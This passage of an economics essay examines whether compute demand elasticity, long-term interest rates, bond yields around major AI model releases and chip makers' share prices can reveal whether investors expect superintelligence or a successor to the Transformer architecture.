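The value of the chips already installed depends on the same condition. Their number is fixed in the short run, so a gain of $k$ puts $k$ times as much capability on the market at once, and the price falls until people buy it all. Each chip's earnings then change by a factor of $k^{\,1-1/\varepsilon}$. A tenfold gain would multiply earnings by 2.2 at an elasticity of 1.5 and reduce them to just over a third of their previous level at 0.7. At the higher elasticity, owners would have a strong reason to buy more chips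 even if the existing ones were enough for superintelligence.

Nobody has measured the elasticity reliably, but one can try to estimate it from recent growth. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of three to ten a year while spending rises 70%, the formula gives an elasticity between 1.2 and 1.5. But this assumes that spending rose only because costs fell. If better models, enthusiasm or fear of rivals would have raised spending anyway, the true figure is lower and could be below 1.

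The elasticity may also change as costs fall. Today, people leave many tasks undone because AI is too expensive or not good enough, so a lower cost can bring in a lot of new work. If AI systems did nearly everything anyone wanted, further savings would reduce spending. A superintelligence would also do work that no present system can do at any price, so the formula is a poor guide to demand for it.

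### Interest rates as a forecast

If chip spending doesn't reveal whether investors expect superintelligence, interest rates might. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, point out that people who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and that people who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason too. Less saving means higher interest rates. In a standard simplified model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

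$$r\approx\rho+m+\gamma g-\tfrac12\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

Here $\rho$ measures impatience, $m$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about that growth. The number $\gamma$ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

With $\rho$ at 1%, $\gamma$ at 1 and no uncertainty or risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives a rate of 11%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the rate is 8%. If investors expected 10% growth to begin in 15 years, a 30-year bond would have to pay a real rate averaging about 7% a year.

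Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Their follow-up, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the theory. In March 2026, Halperin discussed on the Mercatus Center's podcast why rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

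The last term of the formula makes this test less reliable. If $\gamma$ is 2 and uncertainty about growth is ten percentage points, the term lowers the rate by two points. The test is also less reliable if people expect the gains to go to others. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero. In his earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), one-year rates rise to 10–16%. Both models are reasonable, yet their rates differ by more than ten percentage points, so a low rate can't rule out much.

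The signal in interest rates may also be small. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate the growth that would justify AI companies' investment. They get additional growth of between 5 and 58 percentage points in total by 2030, and an expected long-term rate of about 7% a year. Yet the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point. Many other things can move rates that much. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) mention one Federal Reserve governor's argument that recent fiscal policy, including tariffs, was pushing the underlying rate strongly downwards.

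### Bond yields around model releases

Event studies are meant to avoid this problem by looking only at days when AI news arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each date to 30 days after, and also over a window half as long. To see how often chance would produce the same result, they repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates.

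Under the simple theory, yields should rise if releases make investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction. Instead, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many maturities, the probability of a change this large occurring by chance was 4% for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. For those releases, the probabilities were 0.7% and 4%.

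Taken literally, the simplest version of the theory implies that an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would lower it by about 1.5 points, most of a normal economy's growth, which is hard to believe at a time when forecasts of AGI were moving closer. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. AI might shift wealth towards rich people who save much of it, which would raise demand for bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that investors in government debt gain from faster productivity growth, which would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

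*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes the pattern look less certain. It also includes models that anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the average effect was roughly zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the forecast date of AGI closer and those that moved it further away. The two samples differ, and both are small. Investors may think open models spread the benefits more widely, or other news may have happened to fall around these dates.

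Bond markets may well react to AI, but even a clear rise in yields wouldn't show whether investors expected superintelligence or just strong growth. We also couldn't infer anything from it about the architecture or the number of chips.

### Why chip shares can't isolate a new architecture

Chip makers' share prices are more relevant but harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi also looked at Nvidia's share price around the 30 releases. Except for short periods early in the window, it moved about as it did around random dates. Two of the releases came on 30 and 31 January 2025, so their windows include the DeepSeek fall, which shows how easily the effects of different events can be confused.

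A share price reflects expected profits over many years, discounted for time and risk. A new architecture could change how much computation people buy, how much of it Nvidia supplies and how much profit Nvidia makes on each chip. These effects can cancel out. Suppose investors raise their estimate of the chance of a successor to the Transformer from 10% to 20%. If they all believe it would increase Nvidia's value by half, the shares rise by 4.8%. If they all believe it would cut the value by half, the shares fall by 5.3%. If they think the two outcomes are equally likely, the price doesn't change.

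Other news is also much easier to see. In the middle of November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for personal reasons unrelated to AI, and five days later the company published its results. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports a forecast of lower profit margins, $28.1 billion returned to shareholders in the quarter, and no expected revenue from data-centre processors in China. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's competing TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, measured in computing power, had doubled in three months. Anyone using that month's share price to judge investors' opinion of a new architecture would first have had to account for the effects of all this news.

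Comparing several companies might work somewhat better. If a successor to the Transformer no longer needed a KV cache, memory makers should lose value relative to Nvidia, whereas a general fall in demand for AI would hurt both. A company that sold only Transformer chips, as Etched once planned to, would be an even clearer test if its shares traded publicly. But better sparse attention would also reduce the need for memory, so memory shares could fall for the same reason even if no one had replaced the Transformer.
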